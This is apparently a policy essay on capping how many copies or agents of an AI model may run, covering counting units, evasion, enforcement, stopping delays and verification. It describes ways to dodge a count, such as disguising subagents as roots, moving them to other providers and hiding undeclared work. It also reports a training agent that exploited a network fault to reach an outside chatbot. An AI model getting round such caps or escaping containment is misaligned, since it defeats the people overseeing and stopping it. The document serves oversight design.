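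Splitting the allowance wastes places, however. If one of the four subagents needs ten helpers and the others need none, that subagent can start only three, or four if the root gives it the spare place. With a shared allowance it could start all ten, for a total of 15 agents including the root. An agent that crashes may also fail to return its share, so each share should expire after a set time.

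Splitting the allowance suits trees that spread over several companies or machines, where a shared counter would be slow or unreliable. If one program runs the whole tree, a shared allowance is simpler and wastes less. Either approach makes the root's operator responsible for the whole tree, which is practical only if the operator can stop it. When OpenClaw receives a command to stop an agent, it passes the command to all the agent's descendants. If a user resets a conversation and some of its subagents don't stop, OpenClaw reports the failure and does not clear the conversation.

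### One bomber, one warhead

Arms control offers a much simpler method, which is to give each root a fixed number and ignore its actual subagents. From 2011 to 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each country counted the warheads mounted on its missiles, but counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

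Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so a count of loaded weapons would have been zero. Counting everything the bombers could carry would have included many weapons that were in storage. With a fixed number of weapons assigned to each bomber, inspectors only had to count aircraft, which are large and few, and neither country had to reveal how it planned to arm them.

In exchange, the treaty's count left out most of the bombers' capacity. An American B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 50 of them counted as 50 warheads but could have carried 1,000. The number of warheads assigned to each bomber was also a political choice. Under the earlier START I treaty of 1991, the United States counted each of its first 150 bombers equipped for such missiles as ten warheads.

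A government could likewise count each root agent as one. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine any trees, and operators wouldn't have to reveal how their agents divide up work. But a cap of 1,000 would then permit 1,000 Kimi swarms, with up to 301,000 agents in total. It would also encourage operators to replace many small trees with a few huge ones. The rule was safer for bombers because an aircraft's size limits what it can carry, whereas a tree of agents has no such limit unless software imposes one.

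The government could instead count each root as the maximum number of agents its tree is allowed to have at once. A Kimi swarm would then count as 301. A Claude Code workflow would count as 17 if its subagents can't start others. A cap of 1,000 would permit three of the swarms or 58 of the workflows. This overcounts, since a swarm with ten subagents would still use 301 places, but an operator could reduce its count by agreeing to a lower limit. In an emergency, nobody would need a live count of subagents. The method works only if the limits are actually in force, so someone would have to be able to check the operator's settings.

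### Getting round a count of agents

An operator can lower the count by making one agent play several roles, such as planner, programmer and reviewer. This slows the work, as packing several tasks into one conversation does. If a government capped copies to slow the model down or keep agents apart, it would still partly achieve its aim, so this kind of evasion does limited harm.

Moving subagents to another provider is more serious. The root can stay on the capped model and send its tasks to agents on another company's model, or on downloaded weights that the operator runs itself. The count for the seventeen-subagent tree would then fall from 18 to one. The swarm might keep much of its ability, since the root does the planning. Moonshot AI trained only the root, which suggests that ordinary subagents can be good enough. An order could count the root's descendants on every model, but the provider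 of the capped model would see only the root's requests, so it would need the operator's records to apply the rule.

Operators can also disguise subagents as roots. If any agent started by a person or a schedule counts as a root, an agent can schedule another agent, which will then count as a new root with its own full allowance. Separate sessions raise a similar problem. Anthropic describes a feature that lets Claude pass findings between sessions the user started independently. Ten such sessions count as ten roots, but they can work together much as one root and nine subagents would.

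A cap can deal with the schedule by looking at what caused an agent to start:

A subagent is any agent that starts because of another agent's action, whether directly, through a script or through a schedule. It counts separately while it is awake and uses part of the allowance of the root agent it descends from.

This definition wouldn't cover the ten sessions, because a person started each of them. A quota for each operator would cover them, unless the operator spread them over several accounts.

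## Capping computation instead of copies

Unlike a cap on agents, a cap on throughput doesn't need a rule for where one agent ends and the next begins. If a root agent and its seventeen subagents together produce 500 tokens per second, that figure is the same whether they count as one agent or eighteen. The drafter has to choose a unit of work instead, and the main candidates are output tokens, arithmetic operations and hours of equivalent human work.

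### Three units of work

Output tokens are the easiest to count, because providers already count them to bill customers. An inspector adds up the tokens that all of a model's replicas produce in a period and divides by its length in seconds. This method counts a token from a small model the same as one from a large model. Models also split text differently, so the same page may take more tokens in one model than in another.

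Counting arithmetic operations gives large models more weight. The usual rule is

operations per second = 2 × active weights × tokens per second

For each token, a model performs about two operations per weight it uses, because it multiplies by the weight and then adds the result to a running total. Llama 3.1 70B therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger but has only 37 billion active weights, so it needs 74 billion operations and ranks as the smaller model by operation count.

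The rule also leaves out the work of referring back to earlier text, which grows with the length of the history. In a model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B, this work equals the 140 billion operations the rule counts once the history reaches about 53,000 tokens, so the rule can miss more than half of the arithmetic for an agent with a long history.

Adding up the rated speeds of a provider's chips would give an inspector a poor estimate of their output. According to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), Nvidia's H20 chip can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H800. A server with eight H20s wrote 5,700 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek's own H800 servers averaged 14,800. The H20 server had 15% of an H800 server's rated arithmetic speed but produced 39% of its output, although one output figure comes from a benchmark and the other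 from live traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that arithmetic speed mostly limits how fast a chip reads a prompt, while memory speed limits how fast it writes. By the rule above, writing used about 7% of the H800s' rated arithmetic speed and 18% of the H20s'.

Hours of human work come closest to what a government cares about, but they require the most guesswork. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and divides that by the number of tokens in a person's working day. The research group estimated this number in two ways:

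- People think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. GPT-5 would then have done the work of about 80 million people.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million per working day. That gives 2.4 million to 24 million people.

Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks the model could do. If a government had limited OpenAI to the equivalent of 1 million workers, the company would already have complied if the true figure were at the low end of that interval, but would have had to cut its output by more than 99% if it were at the high end.

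OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* also estimates how long users' requests would take a person. By May 2026, 70.2% of users had made a request that it estimated would take a person more than an hour. OpenAI separately reports how long agents run, which is a different measure because an agent can do a day's human work in ten minutes or spend an hour waiting for a test to finish. Among its own daily users, those at the 99th percentile regularly ran agents for more than 60 hours a day in total, which requires running at least three at once.

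To see how the units differ, suppose a model with 7 billion weights and one with 405 billion each produce 100,000 tokens per second, using all their weights for every token. Suppose also that the small model needs 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work and the large one needs 100,000.

| Unit | Small model | Large model | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
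| Operations per second | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ | 58 |
| Hours of human work per hour | 360 | 3,600 | 10 |

A provider under a cap on tokens would do best to run only the large model, while a cap on operations would favour the small one. The ratio of ten is hypothetical, and the real ratio would vary by task. If the small model can't do a task at all, no number of its tokens would equal an hour of human work on that task.

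### Limits that others have proposed

Several existing proposals would limit operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. One of them, by Miotti, would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ operations per second and regulate those above 10¹⁷, for instance through licences. Another, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sets the two levels at 10²⁰ and 10¹⁸. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a legal precedent by requiring cloud companies to report clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough networks, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

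About 50,000 H800 chips have a combined 8-bit rating of 10²⁰ operations per second. The 1,814 chips that served DeepSeek's users in February 2025 had a combined rating of 3.6 × 10¹⁸, so both plans would have regulated but not prohibited them. The same chips perform only half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a limit on operations per second has to specify the number format.

A cap on computation also has to specify which systems' operations to add together. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* defines an "inference compute rate" as the computation behind an AI system's next output, divided by the time since its previous output. That computation includes every calculation that could have changed the output, such as those by other AI systems whose results contributed to it. A root agent's total therefore includes the work of any subagent whose findings it uses, so nobody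 has to count the subagents.

Under Aguirre's definition, two unrelated streams would have separate computation totals, even on the same chip. One of DeepSeek's streams in 2025 used roughly 1.6 trillion operations per second, about 64 million times less than Aguirre's limit, and the limit would have allowed DeepSeek to run any number of unrelated streams. The definition therefore limits how much computation one system or one cooperating group can use, but not how many such systems exist. Aguirre's essay also offers a simpler approximation, the speed of the whole cluster running the model, which would count all the unrelated streams together. A drafter who borrows the limit has to choose which measure to use.

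### Speed against number

A provider's output is the number of streams multiplied by their average speed, so a cap on output still lets the provider run fewer streams faster or more streams slower. Ten streams at 20 tokens per second produce as much as one at 200. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 100,000 tokens, and each step depends on the result of the one before. The single fast stream would finish in about 8 minutes, but the ten slower streams would need about 83 minutes because they couldn't work on the steps in parallel.

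| | Ten streams at 20 tokens per second | One stream at 200 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 200 tokens per second | 200 tokens per second |
| Companies under attack at once | 10 | 1 |
| Time to finish one attack | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time to finish ten attacks | 83 minutes, all together | 83 minutes, one every 8 minutes |

Adding slow streams can't shorten a single attack, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Which arrangement is worse depends on who is trying to stop the attacks. If the provider's staff need half an hour to notice and intervene, they can stop all ten slow attacks before any succeeds, but the fast stream will have finished three. If only the victims can respond, the fast stream may be less harmful, because the first company hit has more than an hour to warn the last one, while the ten slow attacks all succeed at about the same time.

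A drafter can control both the number of streams and their total output by also limiting the speed of each stream. A cap of 1,000 streams at no more than 50 tokens per second each limits total output to 50,000 tokens per second. Without the speed limit, the output allowed under the same cap would have grown more than sixfold between DeepSeek's 2025 and 2026 systems.

Cutting the number of streams can make the remaining ones faster. A stream on DeepSeek's newer system reaches 332 tokens per second when few others are running, according to *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 中财网. If an order removed nine-tenths of the streams and the rest sped up to 332 tokens per second from 138, the speed in ordinary traffic, total output would fall by only 76%.

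As providers buy newer chips, they can more easily respond to a cap on streams by running fewer, faster ones. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* shows that each H200 chip handled a total of 1,388 tokens per second when every user received 30, but only 249 when every user received 100. A provider would have needed 5.6 times as many chips to keep the same total at the higher speed. On the newer B300, the totals were 2,207 and 1,221, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, so the same increase in speed required only 1.8 times as many chips. The totals include both prompts and replies, in the same mix throughout.

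### From chips to individuals

Shiller (2026) also had to choose between counting individuals and measuring work, but for a different reason. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* forecasts how many AI systems might have traits that make them candidates for moral consideration, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. It leaves open whether they would be conscious.

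Shiller separates the number of individuals from the amount of cognitive work because each measure has its own problems. Individuals are hard to tell apart because people can copy and branch software, and one machine may run several models. Adding up basic computations avoids having to tell individuals apart, but the total depends on how heavily people use their chips and means little without some idea of how much computation one mind needs.

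Shiller mainly counts individuals by the roles they play for users. If one model on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, it counts as a hundred individuals. But Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for only about six hours a week, so a million of them would be active for as many hours as 36,000 running continuously.

The report makes one forecast from likely demand and another from the supply of chips. The second uses this conversion:

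minds = total chip capacity × share used for minds ÷ operations per second for one mind

In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform about 6.2 × 10²³ operations per second in 2030. If 0.01% of that goes to digital minds and each needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, an estimate for the human brain, about 60,000 can run at once. If the share is 0.1% and each needs only 1.4 × 10¹², enough for the small model Llama 2 7B to process 100 tokens per second, about 400 million can run. For 2050, the same assumptions give 3 million to 20 billion. Across all the scenarios and shares in the report, the range for 2030 is 780 to 76 billion. The forecast based on demand has a median of 4.8 million for 2030 and a high estimate of 2.3 billion.

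The share accounts for only a factor of ten in the gap between 60,000 and 400 million. The other factor of about 700 comes from the choice of how much computation one mind needs. (Shiller's figure for a larger model, Llama 3 405B, is ten times what the report's own rule gives, but these ranges don't depend on it.)

DeepSeek's service in February 2025 shows how inaccurate such a conversion can be. Its chips had a combined rating of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Dividing that by the figure for a brain gives 3,600 minds, and dividing it by the figure for Llama 2 7B gives 2.6 million. The service was actually running about 93,000 streams. A government that converted chips into copies at a standard rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 25 in either direction, even if it knew the exact number of chips, so it would do better to cap the computation directly.

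### Which tokens count

A cap in tokens still needs a rule about which ones to include. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that DeepSeek's servers found 342 billion of that day's 608 billion input tokens in a cache, so they processed only 266 billion as new text. The same day's traffic could count as any of these totals:

| What the cap counts | Tokens that day | Tokens per second |
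|---|---|---|
| Output | 168 billion | 1.9 million |
| Output and new input | 434 billion | 5.0 million |
| Output and all input | 776 billion | 9.0 million |

By December 2026, nearly all the input on DeepSeek's newer system came from the cache, so including it would have made the total depend mostly on how often agents sent their own histories again. There is little reason to count cached input, since the model has already processed it. New input is harder to leave out, because a model that searches source code for weaknesses may read 100,000 tokens and write ten, and a cap on output would barely restrict it. If the order is meant to restrict that kind of use, it needs a separate limit on new input.

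Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user may never see it. A 500-token answer that follows 20,000 tokens of reasoning counts as 500 or 20,500 tokens, depending on whether the reasoning is included. Excluding it would leave out much of what makes the model capable. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that a model can match one trained with a hundred times as much computation by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Ansari also points out that existing legal thresholds apply to training and don't cover this. Hidden tokens are no harder to count than visible ones, because the provider's servers produce both in the same way.

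Some servers use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. The rejected drafts use up arithmetic but never become part of the text. A cap on operations would include them, and a cap on tokens should leave them out:

Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a model's weights add to all the texts they are extending. It includes reasoning that users don't see and answers that customers discard, but not input tokens or rejected draft tokens.

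### When some tokens do more than others

A token in a command that deletes a database matters more than one in a birthday poem, but both count equally toward a cap on tokens. If casual chat makes up half of a provider's output, the provider could obey an order to halve its tokens by closing the chat service and leaving every agent running at full speed. It might well do so if agents bring in more money. The drafter can prevent this by applying the cap only to streams that can act.

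A more lasting problem is that better models do more with each token. A government could give each model a weight, so that each token counts as five if the model needs a fifth as many tokens as an older one. The ratio varies from task to task, so the government would have to test the models on tasks related to the danger. Epoch AI notes, for example, that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than Epoch's comparison with human thinking would suggest. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tracking whether future systems stay between the low millions and low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. A government could base the weights on regular measurements of that kind.

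Another method needs no tests. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a model's capability as

a × log(training computation) + b × log(inference computation)

where a and b are weights that someone has to choose. If they are equal, a model trained with ten times as much computation reaches the same score with a tenth as much inference, so it would get a tenth of the allowance. The paper calls this measure imperfect. It would miss improvements in training methods, since a newer model can be more capable than an older one that used the same amount of computation. A company could also train a small model on a large one's answers and report only the small model's training. Aguirre's accounting rules deal with this by adding the large model's training to the total.

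The other common reply is to revise the limits regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that a panel of experts meet regularly to update computation limits, and notes that the European Commission can already change the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as software improves, or raise it if AI systems became provably safe.

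Revisions to a computation limit also have to keep up with ordinary demand. Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, by mithils3, puts the figure at 3.2 quadrillion by the company's 2026 developer conference. A limit set at the 2025 level would have cut Google's normal use by more than two-thirds in 2026. The same limit could also have become too loose to contain the danger, because each token might have done more than before.

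Both problems are smaller for an emergency cap on one named model. A token from that model does about as much next week as it does today, so the order needs to weight tokens only if it also covers other models. The limit could be a share of the model's own recent output, such as half its average over the previous three months, so that an order prepared in advance stays up to date. A provider that expected the order could raise the limit by increasing its output beforehand, but it would have to do so for weeks to change a three-month average by much.

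## Checking and enforcing the count

Enforcing any cap requires counting the running copies and stopping those over the limit. Different organisations may do these two jobs. A provider can refuse a request without knowing which agent sent it, while an operator knows only its own agents.

### Who can see what

The owner of a data centre, often a cloud company that rents chips to the provider, knows how many accelerators the provider has, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. From this it can tell busy chips from idle ones and estimate the most tokens they could produce. It can't read encrypted traffic, and the volume of traffic is a poor guide to the number of tokens. At about four letters per token, 50,000 tokens of English per second come to only 0.2 megabytes per second, not counting the formatting that servers add, and reasoning that users don't see may never leave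 the data centre.

The provider has a list of its replicas and handles every request, so it can count streams and tokens. It also knows which account sent each request and how much of the input came from the cache. It can't see what the customer's program does between requests, and sometimes it doesn't know who the customer is, because thousands of people who use a reseller may look like one customer. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts the traffic of OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests on to many providers, at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

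The operator can see its own agent loops and trees, including subagents that run on several providers' models. Websites and other services can record what agents do, such as logging in or uploading a file, so they are best placed to tell how many targets the agents have reached. But they usually can't tell which model is behind an account, and agents' identifiers may be missing or forged.

| Unit | Data-centre owner | Provider | Operator | Websites and services | Who can count them all |
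|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | Chips only | Yes | No | No | The provider |
| Streams | No | Yes | Its own | No | The provider |
| Sessions | No | Partly, by linking requests | Its own | Log-ins only | **No single party** |
| Root agents | No | Only if it runs the loop | Its own | Accounts only | **No single party** |
| Subagents | No | Only if it runs the loop | Its own | Accounts only | **No single party** |
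| Throughput | An upper limit only | Yes | Its own | No | The provider |

The table assumes that one provider serves the model. If several do, no single party can count any of the units.

A government could start a cap on streams or throughput by contacting only the provider, whereas a cap on agents needs reports from thousands of operators. The provider could collect those reports by refusing any request without the IDs of the agent and its parent. Operators could still lie, for example by giving fifty agents the same ID, but the provider would notice if one supposed agent had fifty unrelated histories in progress.

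### From the count to the stop

To enforce a cap, a provider counts the running copies, compares the count with the limit and refuses new work once the count reaches the limit. If the count is already above the limit, the provider also has to pause the excess copies, let them finish or end them.

Refusing new work is usually enough to bring the number of streams under a cap. Suppose the chat service with 1,800 streams is ordered to cut them to 1,000. Each reply takes 20 seconds, so about 90 finish every second. If the service refuses every new request, it reaches the limit in about nine seconds without interrupting anyone, and can then accept 50 new requests per second.

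Agents take much longer to finish. The runs in Anthropic's 2026 incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an order that only blocked new agents could leave a dangerous one working until the next day. The alternatives have their own problems:

- The provider can pause an agent by refusing its next request. The operator keeps the history, so the agent can continue later. But a program that the agent has already started, such as a script that sends emails, keeps running.
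- The operator can end the agent and its programs together. That stops more of the activity, but it may leave work half done, such as a customer database with only some of its records moved.

Cutting off a stream mid-reply is less risky, because an agent loop normally runs a command only after the model has finished writing it.

To stop an agent that has subagents, the operator should first block the whole tree from starting new agents and then stop the existing ones. If the operator pauses only the root, the subagents keep running, and if it ends only the subagents, the root can start more.

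The order also has to specify which agents to stop first. Stopping the newest loses the least work. It also suits an emergency in which agents multiply quickly, because if their number doubles every minute, half of them are less than a minute old. But it would spare a dangerous agent that started early. If the government is worried about attacks on outside systems, the provider should first stop agents that can reach the internet, whatever their age.

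### Counts that arrive late

Even a correct count may be out of date by the time someone acts on it. Suppose the cap is 1,000 agents, one agent starts at minute 0, the number doubles every minute, and the count on the inspector's screen is two minutes old.

| Minute | Agents running | Count on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 9 | 512 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,024 |

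The number of agents passes the cap just before minute 10. The inspector finds out just before minute 12, when about 4,000 are running. If the stop then takes 35 seconds to work and the agents keep multiplying until it does, they reach about 6,000. In general,

peak = limit × 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

Here the total delay is 155 seconds and the doubling time is 60, so the peak is six times the limit.

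The inspector could allow for this by acting when the screen shows 167, a sixth of the cap. But that would also shut down a company with a steady 200 agents, which is well within the cap. Comparing successive counts over a minute or two would help distinguish a steady population from a doubling one.

Making each agent obtain a place before it starts is safer, because the counter records the places it has given out and late reports can't push the population over the cap. But no agent can start while the counter is unreachable. A limit on new agents per minute is a compromise. If the whole population can grow by only 50 a minute, it can exceed the cap by at most about 130 in 155 seconds.

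### How quickly OpenAI can stop a job

OpenAI has published a figure for the last part of this delay. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company contains its most capable models. A central system called Control Room can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

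凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. When the job next requests model output, the server checks its permission and rejects the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. Servers store permissions temporarily, so an old one can remain valid for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

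Two features of the design would suit an emergency cap. The serving system does the check, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse requests until it is working again. Waxell's software instead lets agents start freely when it can't read its counter.

OpenAI's *Control Room* applies the system to research workloads, such as sampling agents to train or evaluate a model, or processing data. A "job" is thus a piece of work that runs under one ID. It may contain one agent or thousands, so it doesn't match any of the units that a cap might count. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If they all belonged to one job, a single order could stop them all. But to cut their number to 1,000, OpenAI would have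 to divide the work into smaller jobs or add a limit inside the job. Control Room is therefore better suited to ending a dangerous piece of work than to enforcing a cap.

The 35-second figure also applies only to OpenAI's research systems. The company runs its public services on a separate, more centralised system. According to 凤凰网, that system can already withdraw a model in an emergency.

People can take far longer than 35 seconds to decide to stop a job. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after 2.5 hours. A cap can avoid much of this delay if servers automatically refuse work once the count reaches a number the government has already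 set.

### Checking a provider's logs

A provider that reaches its cap loses business by refusing requests, so it has a reason to report too few streams. An inspector can start with the provider's logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, designed a log to show whether AI companies have shifted computing power away from making models more capable. Each entry records the chip-hours a piece of work used, the type of chip and the time. Entries for customer requests also record the account, the model and the number of tokens.

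If such a log also included how long each request lasted, an inspector could use Little's law to calculate the average number of streams. To find the peak, the inspector would also need the start times.

The log would be less useful for counting agents, because its entries for customers' requests don't record which agent started which. Entries for a company's own research jobs do list the agents each job started and the agent, if any, that started the job, so an inspector could use them to reconstruct the company's trees of agents.

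A dishonest provider could leave entries out of its log, but the missing work would still have used chips. A thousand accelerators have 336,000 chip-hours in two weeks. If the log and the known idle time account for only 300,000, the provider has to explain the other 36,000. Dean and Larsen think their basic scheme is too easy to cheat, but argue that further checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditor. That error could still hide many copies, since 6% of the chips on DeepSeek's service in February 2025 would have handled about 5,600 streams.

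Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures every two weeks, which is too slow for an emergency. Inspectors inside the company could work faster. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models, would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. Inspectors with similar access could watch a live count of streams. They could also send requests until the system reached its limit, then check that it rejected the next one.

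### Signed hardware reports

Some chips can sign a certificate that identifies the program they are running. In the check Miller explains, the provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program, and an auditor checks that the fingerprint matches the certificate. If the published program refuses a 51st stream, a match shows that the server enforces a limit of 50, and the auditor doesn't have to read any requests.

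This technology is already available, but the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference* by the consultancy noze. Miller estimates that providers using such hardware so far handle 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's tokens. A certificate also covers only the server that issued it. If a provider supplies certificates for twenty servers that allow 50 streams each, the inspector knows that those twenty can't exceed 1,000 streams in total, but doesn't know whether the provider has other servers.

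### Proofs and repeated calculations

Most research on verifying inference is about whether an answer came from the model the provider named, since a provider might secretly substitute a cheaper one. To rule this out, the provider can publish a fingerprint of its weights and supply a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. The proof is data that lets anyone confirm that those weights produced the answer without seeing the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapted a DeepSeek model to work this way, with proofs that stay the same size however long the calculation is.

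Such proofs used to be far too slow for ordinary use. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. noze cites a 2025 system that needed 150 seconds for each token of Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. It also cites a later system, Attestable, that could prove 53 tokens per second for the larger Gemma 4 31B on an H100, though the hardware differs too much for a direct comparison. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a faster system called FlashProve. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that it can prove 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights.

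That is fast enough to check samples, but checking a whole service's output would still take many chips. DeepSeek's service wrote about 1.94 million tokens per second in February 2025. At 110 tokens per second per chip, proving them all would have taken about 17,700 H100s, almost ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used to run the service. Proving a random 1% would have taken about 177. These estimates are rough, because the speed would be different for DeepSeek's model.

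Other methods avoid full proofs. Anchuri and colleagues check samples of the calculation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) shows that methods that prevent a server from reading the requests it processes can also verify its answers, using a few extra tokens. This works only if the provider already uses one of those methods.

An inspector can also repeat some of the provider's work and compare the results. If a share f of the answers are false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

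1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of answers are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the service, so sampling takes little work even for a very large provider.

However, none of these checks can show that the provider has declared everything. If it runs 2,000 streams under a cap of 1,000 and supplies perfect proofs for half of them, every proof will pass. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, but a limit on quantity also requires a way to find undeclared work.

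### Finding undeclared work

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes taps on the network cables. The provider stores the data that passes through and gives the inspector fingerprints of it, so that the provider can't alter the data later. The inspector then picks random parts of the data, and the provider enters them into a secure environment that repeats the calculations and discloses only what both sides agreed to. If the taps cover every cable, an undeclared stream should leave traffic that no declared request explains.

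Inspectors can also measure electricity. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours through a coil outside the chip. He fitted a statistical model to the current during idle time and inference, then used it to detect any other activity. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. When bursts of training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

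This is impressive for detecting secret training, but enforcing a cap on copies means detecting extra streams, which are also inference, so their current may look like permitted work. The method might be more useful for checking that chips the provider has declared idle really are idle, although Kimpson didn't test this. It also depends on the inspector's first recording containing only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may later miss training without giving any sign that something is wrong.

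Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, also treats undeclared computation as a separate problem, one that proofs and repeated calculations can't solve without other measures. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. An emergency cap on one company's model is easier to check because the government can send inspectors to known buildings. For now, the government would have to rely mainly on those inspectors and the provider's logs.

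### Adding up several providers

If several companies serve the same model, someone has to combine their counts. Streams are easy to add because each one runs at a single provider at any moment. If three providers have 700, 500 and 300 streams, the model has 1,500. Agents are harder to add, because an agent that sends requests to two providers appears in both counts.

Resellers can also cause double counting, since OpenRouter and the provider running the model could both report the same tokens. The government can prevent this by taking reports only from companies whose accelerators hold the weights.

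All the providers also have to count at the same moment. If one provider counts at noon and another at 12:05, an operator can keep its agents out of both counts by moving them from the second provider to the first between those times. Adding up each provider's daily peak can make the total too high, because the peaks may come at different hours.

Providers may not want competitors to know how busy they are, but they can calculate a total without revealing their separate figures. Suppose the first provider picks a secret random number, 8,213, adds its 700 streams and passes 8,913 to the second. The second adds 500 and passes on 9,413. The third adds 300 and returns 9,713 to the first, which subtracts the secret number and announces 1,500. Under a cap of 1,000, each provider knows it must cut its streams by a third. The second provider's figure stays private unless the other two share their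 numbers. A provider could still add a false number, so inspectors would have to check each one.

### Copies outside any provider

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The same person may own the hardware, run the replica and operate the agents, so nobody else has a record of them. If the person rents the machines, the cloud company knows how many chips it has rented out but may not know which model the chips are running.

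An operator can run many agents without a large data centre. Ten thousand agents that each generate text a tenth of the time could run on six of the hypothetical eight-chip servers, at about 190 streams per server, if the operator stored the waiting agents' histories elsewhere. A rule that required only owners of thousands of chips to report would miss these agents.

A cap on an open-weight model can restrict the companies that host it, but some of the work they refuse will move to private machines. The official count would then fall further than the real number of copies. A government could ask cloud companies to find out which models their customers are running, and websites could limit what each account can do, whichever model is behind it, but neither measure would produce a complete count. For a model whose weights have never left the company that trained it, this problem arises only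 if someone steals them.

### Counting without reading

An inspector can count streams from the number of requests in progress and tokens from the lengths of the replies, without reading conversations. Counting sessions or agents reveals more about users, because the inspector has to link requests and can then see when each customer was working and how many agents it had.

Some customers have agreements that prevent providers from keeping their text. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log omits these customers' transcripts but still records the account, the time and the number of tokens. Those records would be enough for a cap on streams. If the cap covers only streams that can act, the provider can check each request for a list of tools when it arrives, record whether it has one, and delete the rest of the request.

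Collecting transcripts for inspection would create a risk that they are stolen or misused. Miller recounts how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. This revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter disconnected three providers. An archive of every customer's conversations would be an even more attractive target.

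Some providers now offer private inference, in which only the program inside a protected machine can read the prompt. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing this. Under private inference, neither the provider's staff nor a reseller could inspect a request to see whether it came with tools, so the program inside the machine would have to do the counting and report only totals. An inspector could use the machine's signed certificate to confirm that it was running the right program.

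## Writing the definition and testing it on hard cases

Existing law has no definition of a running copy that a drafter could borrow. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cap how many copies of a model may run. The published summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, doesn't mention a cap. All four are about models, AI systems and the companies that develop them.

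### What existing laws count

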